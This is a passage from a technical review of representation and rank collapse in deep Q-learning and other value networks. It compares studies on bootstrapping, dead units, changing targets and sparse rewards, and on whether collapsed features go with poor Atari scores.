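In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of training choices and concluded that bootstrapping alone cannot explain the collapse. They found that features sometimes collapse without bootstrapping and that bootstrapping does not always lead to collapse.

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the actions in a dataset. This is supervised learning, with no value estimates in the targets. On Atari, the rank of the network's features did not collapse at the usual settings. At large learning rates it did, and many units died, meaning that they output zero for every input. Q-learning failed in the same way at lower learning rates, so bootstrapping may worsen a general weakness rather than create a new one.

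Dead units limit the rank of a layer's features. If 480 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its rank cannot exceed 32. Dead units are a particular problem with ReLU, the activation function that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Once a unit's input is negative for every state, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training on those states cannot revive it. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the number of dead units at the end of training was closely related to the effective rank.

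Changing the activation function could prevent collapse without removing the bootstrapped loss. On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks, a recurrent network kept its rank when its cells used tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1. The rank collapsed when ReLU replaced tanh, and also when an ordinary feedforward ReLU network replaced the recurrent network. On the Atari games Asterix and Gravitar, switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final effective rank by about 67 on average.

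The learning rate had the next largest effect. Reducing it from 0.0003 to 0.00003 lowered the final rank by about 54. The rank is low at both extremes because a network with a very low learning rate remains in an early stage of training, in which it has learned only simple behaviour, while one with a very high learning rate loses units later. Refreshing the target network every 200 steps instead of every 2,500 lowered the rank by about 15, as we would expect if more rounds of bootstrapping do more damage.

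The amount of data had a less consistent effect. In some training curves, networks trained on 5% of the recorded transitions collapsed much more severely than those trained on the full dataset. But in the comparison on Asterix and Gravitar, using 5% changed the final rank by only about 5, with an uncertainty of about 8.

Another experiment tested whether reusing old data causes collapse. Two networks received identical batches in the same order, but only one chose the actions that generated the data. The passive network still ended with a lower rank, so data reuse cannot explain the difference. Like any offline learner, the passive network cannot try an action to correct an overestimate of its value.

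In a variant of this experiment, the researchers copied an agent after 50 million frames, froze the original and let it continue to generate data for the copy. The copy's rank stayed flat with Q-learning but rose with Monte Carlo returns and with behaviour value estimation, which still bootstraps but uses the next action in the data instead of the one with the highest estimated value. Bootstrapping therefore does not always lower the rank, even with ReLU networks and a fixed source of data.

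These results do not refute the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, who showed that removing bootstrapping prevented collapse in their settings. The two groups may have observed different kinds of collapse. Neither theoretical model can describe collapse caused by dead units, because a linear network has none. When the rank of an Atari network falls, we need to know whether its units have died or working units have become too similar, and effective rank alone does not distinguish the two.

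No theory explains well why the rank also falls early in training. Gulcehre and colleagues saw it drop to single digits within a few gradient updates, then rise again. Dead units did not cause this drop. If the target network refreshes only every 2,500 steps, losses of rank that build up over many rounds cannot have caused it either, because the network is still fitting its first set of targets.

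### Changing targets and missing rewards

Lyle and colleagues argue in their paper on capacity loss that a sequence of different targets can damage a network even without bootstrapping. The correct values change whenever an agent finds a new source of reward or improves its policy. A network that has learned similar features for states with similar values may then have to separate those states again.

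One experiment tested whether changing a network's targets reduces its capacity to fit new ones, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A randomly initialised network assigned a target number to each image, and a second network learned to predict these numbers. The second network then continued training from its existing weights on a new set of targets, 30 times in all. Smaller networks fitted each new set less well within the same number of steps. Networks with around a million parameters improved instead, apparently because they had far more capacity than 1,000 images required. Changing targets can therefore cause a loss of capacity, but only when the task is hard enough for the network.

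Atari agents showed the same effect, but more modestly. Lyle and colleagues saved copies of the agents during training and trained each copy on random targets. In most games, later copies fitted these targets somewhat worse. This loss is distinct from a loss of rank, though. In games with frequent rewards, the networks became worse at fitting new targets without a consistent downward trend in feature rank. And in the grid world of Kumar and colleagues, rank collapsed even when each round started with a new network, so damage to the weights from old targets cannot have been the cause.

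If an agent never finds a reward, the correct value of every state is zero. A network can output zero because its head weights are zero or because its features are. If only the head weights are zero, the features still distinguish the states, so the network can recover quickly once a reward appears. A network whose ReLU units are all stuck at zero computes the same function but may be unable to recover.

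Lyle and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which many heads share the same features. The head weights are random and fixed, and only the features train. As the number of heads goes to infinity, the features follow

Φ(t) = exp( −t(I − γP) ) Φ(0)

when there is no reward. Each component of the features shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix P. The component that is the same in every state has λ = 1. With γ = 0.99, it shrinks at a rate of only 0.01, while a component with λ = 0.5 shrinks at 0.505. At time 5, the first still has 95% of its original size and the second has 8%. The features therefore become nearly identical across states long before they vanish. If the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, the effective rank approaches 1, while the feature rank, which has a fixed threshold, goes to zero.

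Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, argues more generally that this kind of training can make features reflect the environment's transition structure. Here, the components that last longest are those that change least from one state to the next.

The analysis does not explain why frequent rewards should protect a network. If the head weights scale in a way that keeps the reward in the equation, the features approach

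(I − γP)⁻¹ R εᵀ

where ε is a random vector. The first part, (I − γP)⁻¹R, is the vector of correct values for the policy. Every unit therefore ends up as a multiple of the same value function, and the features have rank 1. With another scaling, the reward drops out of the equation and the features vanish even when there are rewards. So in the limit of long training, the model predicts collapse either way. Real agents differ in that their heads train too and their policies change before the features can settle.

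The closest practical case is QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts many points of the distribution of returns instead of the average. Without reward, all of its outputs have to fit zero. Its features collapsed most when rewards were rare, as the model would suggest. Agents that also had to predict random signals kept a higher feature rank, which fits the idea that a network needs varied targets to distinguish between states.

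### Alignment of consecutive states

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed another mechanism in *DR3* (2022), in which the randomness of gradient descent can act like an extra penalty during training. In supervised learning, this penalty favours solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the parameters, which often helps generalisation. With bootstrapped targets, the penalty has an additional term that shrinks as the inner product of the gradients for a state and its successor grows. This pushes the features of consecutive states towards each other, an effect called co-adaptation.

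We can see why this could be harmful from a single update of a linear learner. If the agent takes the same action in s and s′, the update changes both the estimate and its target. It multiplies the error by

1 − α( ‖φ(s)‖² − γ φ(s)·φ(s′) )

Suppose φ(s) has length 1 and γ is 0.99. If φ(s) and φ(s′) are orthogonal, the bracket is 1. If they are identical, the target moves almost as far as the estimate, so the bracket is 0.01 and the error shrinks about a hundred times more slowly. If φ(s′) points in the same direction as φ(s) but is twice as long, the bracket is −0.98 and the error grows with every repetition.

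Co-adaptation can occur without representation collapse in the wider sense. If consecutive states have a cosine of 0.99, their features are about 8 degrees apart, and features 11 steps apart could be nearly at right angles. The features of an episode could then cover many directions even though each state is hard to separate from the next. Effective rank could be high despite this similarity, while a measure that compares only consecutive states could overstate the collapse across the whole task.

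### Evidence of too little generalisation

Other researchers find that bootstrapping makes networks treat states too separately. Temporal-difference (TD) learning methods, including Q-learning, bootstrap from the next state. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) studied interference, the effect that an update for one state has on another, and measured it as the inner product of the gradients at the two states.

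One experiment measured how an update at one state changed a network's loss at states up to 30 steps earlier or later. The networks were trained on recordings of expert play in three Atari games. When the targets came from actual returns or from a fully trained network, an update usually also reduced the loss at states within about ten steps. With Q-learning, this reduction was more than ten times smaller, and with some optimisers the loss at nearby states rose slightly.

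One experiment varied the amount of bootstrapping with TD(λ), which mixes bootstrapped targets with actual returns. Raising λ towards 1 makes the targets depend less on the network's own estimates. On Ms. Pac-Man, it also made the gradients of nearby states more similar. Less bootstrapping therefore led to more generalisation, which seems to contradict the theory that bootstrapping makes states too similar.

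Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of why generalisation and temporal-difference learning may conflict. Suppose that there are no rewards, γ is 1, and a network's predictions along a sequence of states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each prediction is 1 below the next, so every prediction should increase, and an update that raises them all together helps everywhere. If the predictions are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors have the same size but alternate in sign. The same update then helps at only half the states, so strong generalisation does harm. Among their DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, those with both high interference and frequent changes of sign performed much worse.

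Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the order in which TD learning corrects its errors. For a table of values and a fixed policy, an error along an eigenvector of P shrinks as

exp( −t(1 − γλ) )

With γ = 0.99, an error that changes sign at every step has λ = −1 and shrinks at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times as fast as an error that all states share. TD learning therefore fits sharp differences between neighbouring states before the broad pattern of values, whereas with Monte Carlo targets every error shrinks at the same rate. A neural network that fits these sharp differences early may learn to treat neighbouring states separately and continue to do so later.

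The decay rate is the same as in the analysis of vanishing features, but here it applies to errors. Without rewards, the correct values are zero, so the estimate is the error, and the part that all states share lasts longest. With frequent rewards, the sharp parts of the true values appear in the estimates first. Whether the process makes states look alike or separates them can therefore depend on the task's rewards.

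To test their theory, Lyle and colleagues measured what they call update rank. They made a separate update for each transition in a set and recorded how it changed the values of all the sampled states. This gives a matrix with one row per update. For a table, only the diagonal entries would be non-zero, so the matrix would have full rank. For a network with a single parameter, every row would be a multiple of the same vector, so the rank would be 1.

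DQNs trained on Atari games with frequent rewards started with a low update rank. The rank rose significantly after about five million frames and ended above that of a randomly initialised network. Without rewards, it remained low. The researchers also trained agents on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. One of these agents had one network that learned only the values and another that learned the policy. The value network had the higher update rank early in training, which again points to TD learning.

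If early targets teach a network to separate states too much, a new network trained directly on the final values should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues found that such networks were more consistent when noise altered the image or when given a mixture of two screens. This supports the theory, but the new networks also had fixed targets throughout training, which alone could make them generalise better.

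### Whether the two results conflict

Both sides agree that networks tend to treat states alike in tasks without reward. In tasks with frequent rewards, they measure different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree. One side measures feature similarity, which describes what a new linear head would receive, while the other measures interference and update rank, which describe what happens when every layer of the network can change.

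For two states and the same action, the inner product of the gradients has two parts:

φ(s)·φ(u) + (the contribution of the hidden layers)

The first part comes from the head and is the only part left when the features are frozen. The second part depends on the inputs to the hidden layers and on the head weights, and it can be much larger than the first if those weights are large.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer with two units, and the inputs for two states are orthogonal and have length 1. The states' features are (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), and a head with weights −1 and 10 gives them values of 0 and 1. The cosine between the features is 0.995, so they look almost completely collapsed. But because the inputs are orthogonal, the hidden layer's weights add nothing to the inner product between the two values' gradients, while they add 101 to the inner product of each gradient with itself.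 The cosine between the full gradients is therefore only 0.01, and an update to the whole network at the first state changes the second state's value by about 1% as much as the first's. If we freeze the features and train a new head, an update at the first state changes both values by almost the same amount.

A network can generalise too little during its own training even though a linear learner that reuses its features generalises too much. It is therefore wrong to infer that the features are good enough for reuse because update rank is high, or that the original network generalises too widely because feature rank is low.

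The experiments also differ in how the agents were trained and which states were compared. Kumar and colleagues found the clearest collapse when they trained on a fixed dataset or made many updates for each new observation. Lyle and colleagues measured update rank in agents that kept collecting data. Bengio and colleagues mainly compared states within 30 steps of each other, whereas researchers usually compute effective rank on states drawn at random from across the data. A network could separate neighbouring states well while its features lie in only a few directions, or separate them poorly while its features span many.

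Bengio and colleagues compared networks on both the number of factors captured in the last hidden layer and interference, the effect of an update on nearby states. Early in training, networks that learned to play from scratch appeared to capture fewer factors than networks that learned from expert recordings. Updates to the networks that learned from scratch also helped nearby states more. The collapse theories would predict this combination of fewer factors and more generalisation. However, the difference in the hidden layer faded as training went on, while the interference stayed roughly constant.

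## Collapse observed in trained agents

Trained value networks often use only a small part of their feature space, but how small depends on the training method, the task and the measure. The lowest feature ranks come from agents that train for a long time on old data. Results are more mixed for agents that keep collecting new data, and in a few experiments their features became more distinct.

### Offline training and data reuse

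Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs offline on five Atari games, with five runs per game, using 5% of the transitions that an earlier DQN had recorded while it learned. They computed the effective rank from 2,048 transitions, enough to detect all 512 directions that the last hidden layer could provide. After an initial period of learning, the rank fell, often ending between 20 and 100, or roughly 4% to 20% of the available directions.

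Rank still fell when the dataset was four times as large. It also fell under conservative Q-learning, an offline method that keeps the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data low, so overestimation alone is less likely to be the cause.

We cannot tell from these figures whether 20 to 100 directions are too few, because the optimal values for Atari games are unknown. Kumar and colleagues trained networks in a grid world, where the optimal values are known. A network trained directly on those values kept a much higher rank than one trained by Q-learning. The gap shrank to about 5 directions in a version of the grid world that gave each cell its own input unit. How the states are encoded therefore affects how far the features collapse, even if the task's rules stay the same.

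Online agents reuse data too, though less heavily. A standard DQN makes one update for every four steps in an Atari game. Researchers want more updates per step so that the agent needs less play to learn. When Kumar and colleagues made more updates per step, the rank fell earlier and further. With fewer updates, it sometimes rose. They found the same pattern on 16 games with Rainbow, which adds six later improvements to DQN, so those improvements do not remove the problem.

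The extra training should account for part of the earlier fall in rank. An agent that makes four updates per step trains 16 times as much per step as a standard DQN. If the rank always fell after 16 million updates, it would fall after 4 million steps in that agent and after 64 million in a standard DQN. The earlier fall alone therefore does not show that an update does more damage when the data are older.

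### Data reuse in simulated robots

Kumar and colleagues also ran tests on simulated robots from the Gym collection, whose actions are sets of continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint. A DQN cannot have a separate output for every such action, so they used soft actor-critic (SAC). In SAC, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, uses bootstrapping to learn their value. The critic receives both the state and the action as input, so its features describe the two together.

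When SAC trained offline on 20% of an earlier agent's transitions, the critic's rank fell in all three tasks tested. During online training, the rank increased in the simpler tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), but in Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, more updates per step lowered it.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) covers 234 online runs of SAC with heavy data reuse and partly disagrees. In Walker2d and Ant, the rank kept falling after learning had started, and it fell further with more updates per step. In HalfCheetah, it dropped only 5% to 10% from its peak after learning began. Yet about three quarters of that critic's units were dormant, meaning they gave almost no output for any input in the sample. A network with a nearly stable rank can therefore still look badly damaged when we count its dormant units.

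The measured loss of rank also depends heavily on the starting point. In 204 of the 234 runs, the rank was highest before any training, so almost every critic lost rank relative to its initial state. An untrained network is a doubtful baseline, because random weights can spread states over many directions that are useless for the task. But if we measure the loss only from a point after learning has begun, we miss any useful directions that the network lost before then.

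Some of the classifications are also borderline. In Ant, the median share of dormant units was between 0.507 and 0.517 at every level of data reuse, just above the paper's cut-off of 0.5 for collapse. Agents with two or four updates per step therefore only narrowly count as collapsed. Hopper did not meet the criterion even with 16 updates per step, which agrees with the earlier result of Kumar and colleagues.

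### Rare and frequent rewards

In their paper on capacity loss, Lyle and colleagues followed agents that trained online for 200 million frames of Atari. They saved each network every 10 million frames and measured its feature rank on states from the replay buffer, with a threshold of 0.01. The agents were QR-DQN, double DQN and a double DQN that also had to predict random signals. (Double DQN reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and valuing it with another.) They ran each agent three times per game.

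The feature rank fell consistently only in games where rewards were rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must get past several hazards before it earns its first points. It did not fall consistently in Pong, where one side or the other scores often.

The two games differ in much more than their rewards, so a modified version of Pong offers a cleaner comparison. It removes the negative reward the agent receives when its opponent scores, but keeps the screen and rules the same. An agent early in training rarely wins a point, so it now receives almost no reward. One agent's features collapsed in this version and later recovered, so a collapse during training need not be permanent.

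Lyle and colleagues then measured Rainbow's feature rank on all 57 Atari games, and the division between games with rare and frequent rewards became less clear. In most games, the rank fell after the first saved network, at 10 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, it had often risen sharply before that. Lyle and colleagues suggest that the rank rises early because the network learns to separate screens that look alike but have different targets.

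The later decline in rank is surprising because an improving agent reaches new parts of the game, which makes its replay buffer more varied. If the features stayed fixed, this variety would tend to raise their rank. The pressure towards similar features must have been strong enough to outweigh this effect.

The early rise might partly reflect growth in the features as the network learns to predict larger values. The threshold for feature rank is fixed, so this growth alone can raise the count.

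### Correlation between units

Mavrin and colleagues measured the average squared covariance between units in DQNs on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game. The median across games rose for about 6 million frames and then stayed roughly level until training ended at 20 million. Most of the change therefore came earlier in training than Lyle and colleagues' first measurement. Even if covariance levelled off early, the rank could still decline over the next 180 million frames.

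Mavrin and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that DQN learns to limit the correlation between its units, although its loss has no term for this. But covariance also depends on the size of the outputs. If every unit's output doubles, each covariance becomes four times as large and its square 16 times as large, while the correlations stay the same. A network's predictions usually start near zero and grow as it finds rewards. If its features grow as well, much of the rise in the first 6 million frames could come from that growth.

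Low covariance can also be misleading, as in the game Bowling. In two of the three runs, DQN learned nothing useful and the covariance was almost zero. Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the features were nearly independent of each other. But the units may instead have hardly responded to the screen, since a unit with a constant output has zero covariance with every other unit. Even independent units with a variance of 1 would have an average squared covariance of about 0.03 by chance in a batch of 32 states. We would need to know the units' variances to tell independent units from inactive ones.

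### Correlation between states

Covariance between units leaves open how similar two particular states look to a new learner. Sathish and colleagues measured this more directly, as the average Pearson correlation between the features of different states. For a standard DQN, the values at the end of training were:

| Task | Average correlation between states |
|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.999 |
| Asterix (MinAtar) | 0.957 |
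| Space Invaders (MinAtar) | 0.953 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.536 |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | 0.425 |

In Space Invaders, the average correlation tended to increase during training, so training made the states' features more alike. A high final correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because the features may have been highly correlated from the start.

This is a particular concern in Mountain Car. The car's position normally ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, while its velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so position dominates the input unless the researcher rescales it. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles every feature. Two slow-moving cars at positions −0.4 and −0.8 would then have almost proportional features, with a correlation close to 1, before any training. Bias terms add a component that is the same in every state, which can also keep the correlation high. The value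 of 0.999 may therefore be due more to how the states are encoded as inputs than to Q-learning.

The three MinAtar games have the same kind of input, and the agent can earn rewards often in all of them, but their feature correlations range from 0.425 to 0.957. Frequent rewards evidently do not guarantee distinct features, nor do simplified images prevent them.

These correlations cannot be converted into ranks. Suppose that 100 states have feature vectors of length 1, each with a mean of zero across its units, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.953. The feature matrix then has one singular value of 9.76 and 99 of 0.217. Its effective rank is 99, close to the maximum of 100, but a linear learner would need many small steps to separate the states. The DQNs of Sathish and colleagues could therefore have had a high effective rank despite their high correlations.

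Here too, the rank depends on the formula. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) uses squared singular values, which would give the same 100 states a rank of 79 instead of 99.

### Features that settled or became more distinct

Wang and colleagues found little sign that the features of different states became steadily more similar during training. They trained DQNs to reach a goal in a maze of 15 × 15 pixels, using 30 combinations of activation function, layer size and auxiliary task (something extra the network must predict, such as the agent's position). They ran each combination five times, for 300,000 steps per run. Orthogonality, which is high when the features of different states point in different directions, levelled off at about the same time as the agent's return, though in a few agents it kept rising slowly.

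The states for this measurement came from a random policy, so they covered the maze whether or not the trained agent still visited all of it. This makes the result easier to interpret than measurements on a replay buffer, whose contents change with the policy. The agents received a reward only at the goal, but each episode started at a random position, which made the goal fairly easy to find. They did not face the long periods without reward that occur in Montezuma's Revenge.

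Orthogonality can also settle at a low level. In the plain DQN with 32 ReLU units and no auxiliary task, it was so small that most states had features pointing in nearly the same direction. The fuzzy tiling activation turns each number into 20 outputs, most of them zero. Networks that used it generally had more orthogonal features, because the features of two states overlap only where both have non-zero outputs. The maze results are evidence against the idea that similarity must keep growing during training, but they are consistent with the claim by Sathish and colleagues that a plain DQN can have very similar features for different states.

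Wang and colleagues also trained Rainbow for 200 million frames on the full Atari versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. Orthogonality rose well above its level in the untrained network, whereas Lyle and colleagues found that rank declined in Rainbow on most games. These results may be compatible, because the two groups examined different layers. Wang and colleagues measured the 3,136 outputs of the last convolutional layer, and a hidden layer of 512 units comes between these and the predicted values. In the maze too, two hidden layers of 64 units followed the features they measured. The states could be distinct at the measured layer and become similar in later layers.

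The measures also differ, and orthogonality can rise while rank falls. Suppose the feature vectors of 100 states start with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair, and training turns them into two groups of 50 identical vectors, with the groups orthogonal to each other. Orthogonality rises from 0.1 to about 0.5, but the rank drops from 100 to 2.

### Recent agents and larger networks

Most of the measurements above come from DQN and agents built on it before 2020. More recent forms of Q-learning also lose rank, and the loss is not limited to training on fixed datasets. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, studied Parallelized Q-Networks (PQN), a method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. As PQN trained online on Atari, its feature rank declined progressively, more of its units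 became dormant, and the variance of its features became concentrated in a few directions.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues saw a similar loss of rank in an image classifier when they repeatedly shuffled the labels during training. The classifier did not bootstrap, so the result supports the view that changing targets alone can cause collapse. PQN has changing targets and also bootstraps, so we cannot infer from this result how much of its decline comes from changing targets.

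Rank can also decline in agents that plan ahead. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) examines UniZero, which learns a model of how its games work and uses it to choose actions. When UniZero trained on eight Atari games together, the rank of one of its hidden layers fell. The paper uses an entropy-based measure of rank on batches of 256 sequences, so we can compare the direction of the change with the DQN results but not its size.

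In Lyle and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, networks with more parameters coped better with a series of new targets. In deep reinforcement learning, however, larger networks can keep fewer directions in use. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose Atari results average three runs, reports that deeper networks had more dormant units and a lower effective rank by Kumar and colleagues' definition. The gradients in these networks also became very small, and the capacity that extra layers add in principle does not help if the training signal barely reaches those layers.

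*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar effect of size in SimBa, a recent network design for reinforcement learning. Small SimBa networks remained healthy throughout training. In large networks with no connections removed, the critic's share of dormant units rose late in training and its gradients shrank. Dormancy is one form of collapse, but it is not a measure of rank, so these results do not show how similarly the remaining active units represented different states.

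The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the features. Saheb Pasand and colleagues compared RAdam, a common optimiser, with one that also estimates the curvature of the loss. On nearly all of the ten Atari games in this test, the second optimiser gave PQN features whose variance was more equal across directions. Adding more skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, had a similar effect, though neither change was designed to spread out the features.

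Value networks thus lose rank during training in several newer agents as well as in older ones, but the severity depends on choices that have little to do with Q-learning itself. The evidence on similarity between individual states is narrower. The newer studies mainly track rank, dormant units and the spread of variance. The correlations above 0.95 come from a plain DQN on three small tasks, and only Space Invaders has a curve showing that training raises the correlation.

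## Whether collapsed features go with poor scores

If a network can play well with collapsed features, researchers cannot judge from its score whether another learner could use those features. Picking the network that plays best would be enough to find reusable features if collapse always lowered a network's score.

In principle, a network can play well with very few feature directions. Suppose the best action in a game is to move left in half of its states and right in the other half. A network that gives every state in one half the features (1, 0) and every state in the other half (0, 1) can play perfectly with a rank of 2, even if the game has thousands of states. But if a new task requires different actions in states from the same half, no head can learn it from these features.

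### Scores that fall with rank

Kumar and colleagues tracked both effective rank and score during training. In their offline experiments, scores generally fell along with rank, and eventually both collapsed. Scores for conservative Q-learning declined similarly. In the online experiments, making more updates per step caused agents to lose rank earlier, and those agents also scored worse.

Their explanation is that a low-rank network cannot fit its targets. This agrees with their grid-world results, where the error of a linear fit to the optimal values rose. On Atari, they instead measured the gap between the network's predictions and its bootstrapped targets. On Seaquest, this gap widened as the rank fell, and the score stopped improving.

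The linear-fit error matters most for reuse because it measures the best any new linear head could do. If a new head cannot fit the values of the old task, it will probably do poorly on a related task too. The gap on Seaquest is harder to interpret because it also grows with the values, even if the features are no worse. Extra updates can also inflate the value estimates, which may lower the score regardless of the rank. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that collapse is the only problem in deep Q-learning.

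The more recent paper *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* introduces a training method called SCORER and tests it on MinAtar Breakout. SCORER's effective rank stayed close to the maximum for almost all of training, while the baseline took about 40 million steps to reach a similar rank. SCORER's lead in score was largest during those 40 million steps. But its weights also grew larger than the baseline's, so this comparison, like the earlier one, does not isolate the effect of rank. The paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot establish causality.

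### Rainbow on hard games

Lyle and colleagues compared feature rank with score across the Atari games on which Rainbow does not beat human players. They used human-normalised scores, which put random play at 0 and the average human at 1. In most games, either the feature rank was low and Rainbow scored below 0.5, or the rank was high and Rainbow tended to score better.

They conclude that learning appears to require a sufficiently high feature rank. In the run on modified Pong where the features collapsed and later recovered, the agent's score began to improve only after the recovery, which supports this conclusion.

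The comparison across games is weaker evidence, because it leaves out every game on which Rainbow beats humans. Any of those games on which Rainbow had a low rank would be a counterexample. The games also differ in how often they give rewards, which affects both rank and score. An agent that never finds a reward scores badly, and its features may also shrink towards zero, which would lower their rank.

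The Pong run avoids the problem of comparing different games, and the order of events fits the claim. But the agent may simply have started to find rewards, which would first give its features something to distinguish and later raise its score.

Lyle and colleagues do not consider a high rank sufficient for good performance, because an agent must also explore well, work out which actions led to a reward and keep its updates stable. On Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, neither Rainbow nor a version of it trained to preserve its features made consistent progress, and collapse did not seem to be the reason.

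In the Bowling runs of Mavrin and colleagues, a measure of collapse also indicated healthy features even though the agent failed. The two runs with almost no covariance between units scored worse than an agent that acts at random. Whether the units were independent or merely inactive, researchers could not have used covariance to identify the failed runs.

### Narrow and broad sweeps of settings

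Gulcehre and colleagues tested whether the link between rank and score holds across a wide range of training choices. They trained agents offline on recorded data from three sources:

- bsuite, a collection of small tasks such as catching a falling object or balancing a pole.
- Atari games, with data from the RL Unplugged collection.
- SeekAvoid, a DeepMind Lab task in which the agent collects apples and avoids lemons. It sees only part of its surroundings and therefore needs memory.

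The researchers first ran a narrow sweep on Atari, with one algorithm, batches of 32 transitions and a few learning rates. Agents with a higher effective rank tended to score better, as Kumar and colleagues had found. They then added other models and many more settings. Some runs used 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 and lasted for 20 million updates, ten times the usual length. Others varied the activation function, the amount of data and the loss. In this broader sweep, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

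Some agents with collapsed features scored as well as the best agents in the narrow sweep, while some agents with a high rank scored badly. For example, DQN scored better with the Adam optimiser than with RMSProp but tended to have a lower rank. DQN also outscored behaviour cloning despite having a much lower rank, but this is weaker evidence because behaviour cloning can rarely do much better than the player it imitates.

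Rank and score diverged more clearly in the experiment where copied agents learned from a frozen original's data. With Q-learning, the copy's score collapsed even though its rank stayed flat. With Monte Carlo returns or behaviour value estimation, the score fell less severely, and the rank rose. A loss of rank therefore cannot explain why these agents got worse.

The link did not disappear everywhere. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQNs with 256 combinations of settings on Asterix, where rewards are frequent, and Gravitar, where they are rare. They then compared the average normalised scores of networks above and below the median rank:

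| Game | Activation function | Score advantage of high-rank networks |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | ReLU | 0.089 ± 0.025 |
| Asterix | ReLU and tanh combined | 0.007 ± 0.013 |
| Gravitar | ReLU | 1.146 ± 0.163 |
| Gravitar | tanh | 0.185 ± 0.118 |
| Gravitar | ReLU and tanh combined | 0.569 ± 0.098 |

For tanh networks on Asterix, the difference was within 0.01 of zero. The advantage was much larger with ReLU than with tanh, and on Gravitar than on Asterix. Lyle and colleagues also found the clearest collapse where rewards were rare, but two games are too few to establish that rare rewards explain the difference between Gravitar and Asterix.

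With ReLU networks and long training, rank and score were correlated on most Atari games. Scores were poor only when the rank was extremely low, so moderate losses of rank may do little harm. In the bsuite tasks, agents did badly once the effective rank had fallen to 1. Every unit was then dead (the formula gives 1 even when all the features are zero), so the network predicted the same values in every state and was bound to fail. When the rank was low but above 1, agents could still solve Catch, the falling-object task.

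On SeekAvoid, rank and score were not strongly correlated. However, the agents there used recurrent networks with tanh, whose rank never collapsed, so we cannot infer from this result how a severe collapse would have affected scores.

A low rank may help if the network discards details that do not matter. Gulcehre and colleagues shifted or rescaled the screen in six Atari games while the agents played. DQN kept more of its original score than behaviour cloning did, despite having a lower rank. The two agents differ in more than rank, but the result shows that robust play does not require a high rank. Discarding details could still hurt when the features are reused, because a detail that is irrelevant to the source task may be essential to the target task.

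### Three phases of learning

Whether a low rank is a bad sign also depends on when in training it occurs. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline DQNs with ReLU units:

1. **Simple behaviours.** The rank drops abruptly and then starts to rise. Scores are low because the agent has not yet learned much, but the drop itself does no visible damage. In some runs, scores improved while the rank was falling.
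2. **Complex behaviours.** The rank rises and usually levels off, and the agent learns to score well.
3. **Underfitting.** The rank collapses again, often to 1, as many units die. The score often collapses too.

Not every agent goes through all three phases. A DQN with a learning rate of 0.0004 went through them on Ms. Pac-Man, but on Ice Hockey, where most of the recorded play was poor, the same set-up never got beyond simple behaviours. The underfitting phase appeared only in offline agents that bootstrap, and only when training lasted long enough, and suitable settings could prevent it.

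A network with a rank of 10 may have barely begun to learn, or it may have learned a good policy and then lost it. Researchers who measure rank only once, at the end of training, cannot distinguish these cases. The length of training can also change the correlation they find between rank and score, because it affects how many agents have reached each phase.

### How a third factor creates or hides a correlation

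The learning rate can make rank and score rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. At very low rates, agents may still be in the phase of simple behaviours when training ends, and at very high rates they may already be underfitting. Rank and score are low in both cases and high at rates in between. This produces a strong correlation across learning rates, but does not show that raising an agent's rank at a given learning rate would raise its score.

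Errors in the value estimates might similarly lead the agent to choose bad actions and also cause its features to collapse. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQNs for 20 million updates, those with larger value errors had lower feature ranks on most games. If the errors cause both problems, raising the rank directly would leave the errors in place.

A third factor can also hide a real relationship. Consider four invented agents:

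| Activation function | Effective rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50 | 40 |
| ReLU | 100 | 60 |
| tanh | 150 | 30 |
| tanh | 200 | 50 |

With either activation function, the agent with the higher rank scores 20 points more. Across all four agents, the correlation between rank and score is exactly zero, because the tanh networks have higher ranks but lower scores on average. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend within groups disappears or reverses once the groups are combined. Gulcehre and colleagues checked for this by dividing their results into groups with similar settings, and found no consistent trend that vanished when they combined the groups. The broad sweep therefore does not seem to mask a general link between rank and score, though it does combine ReLU networks, in which the two are related, with tanh networks, in which they mostly are not.

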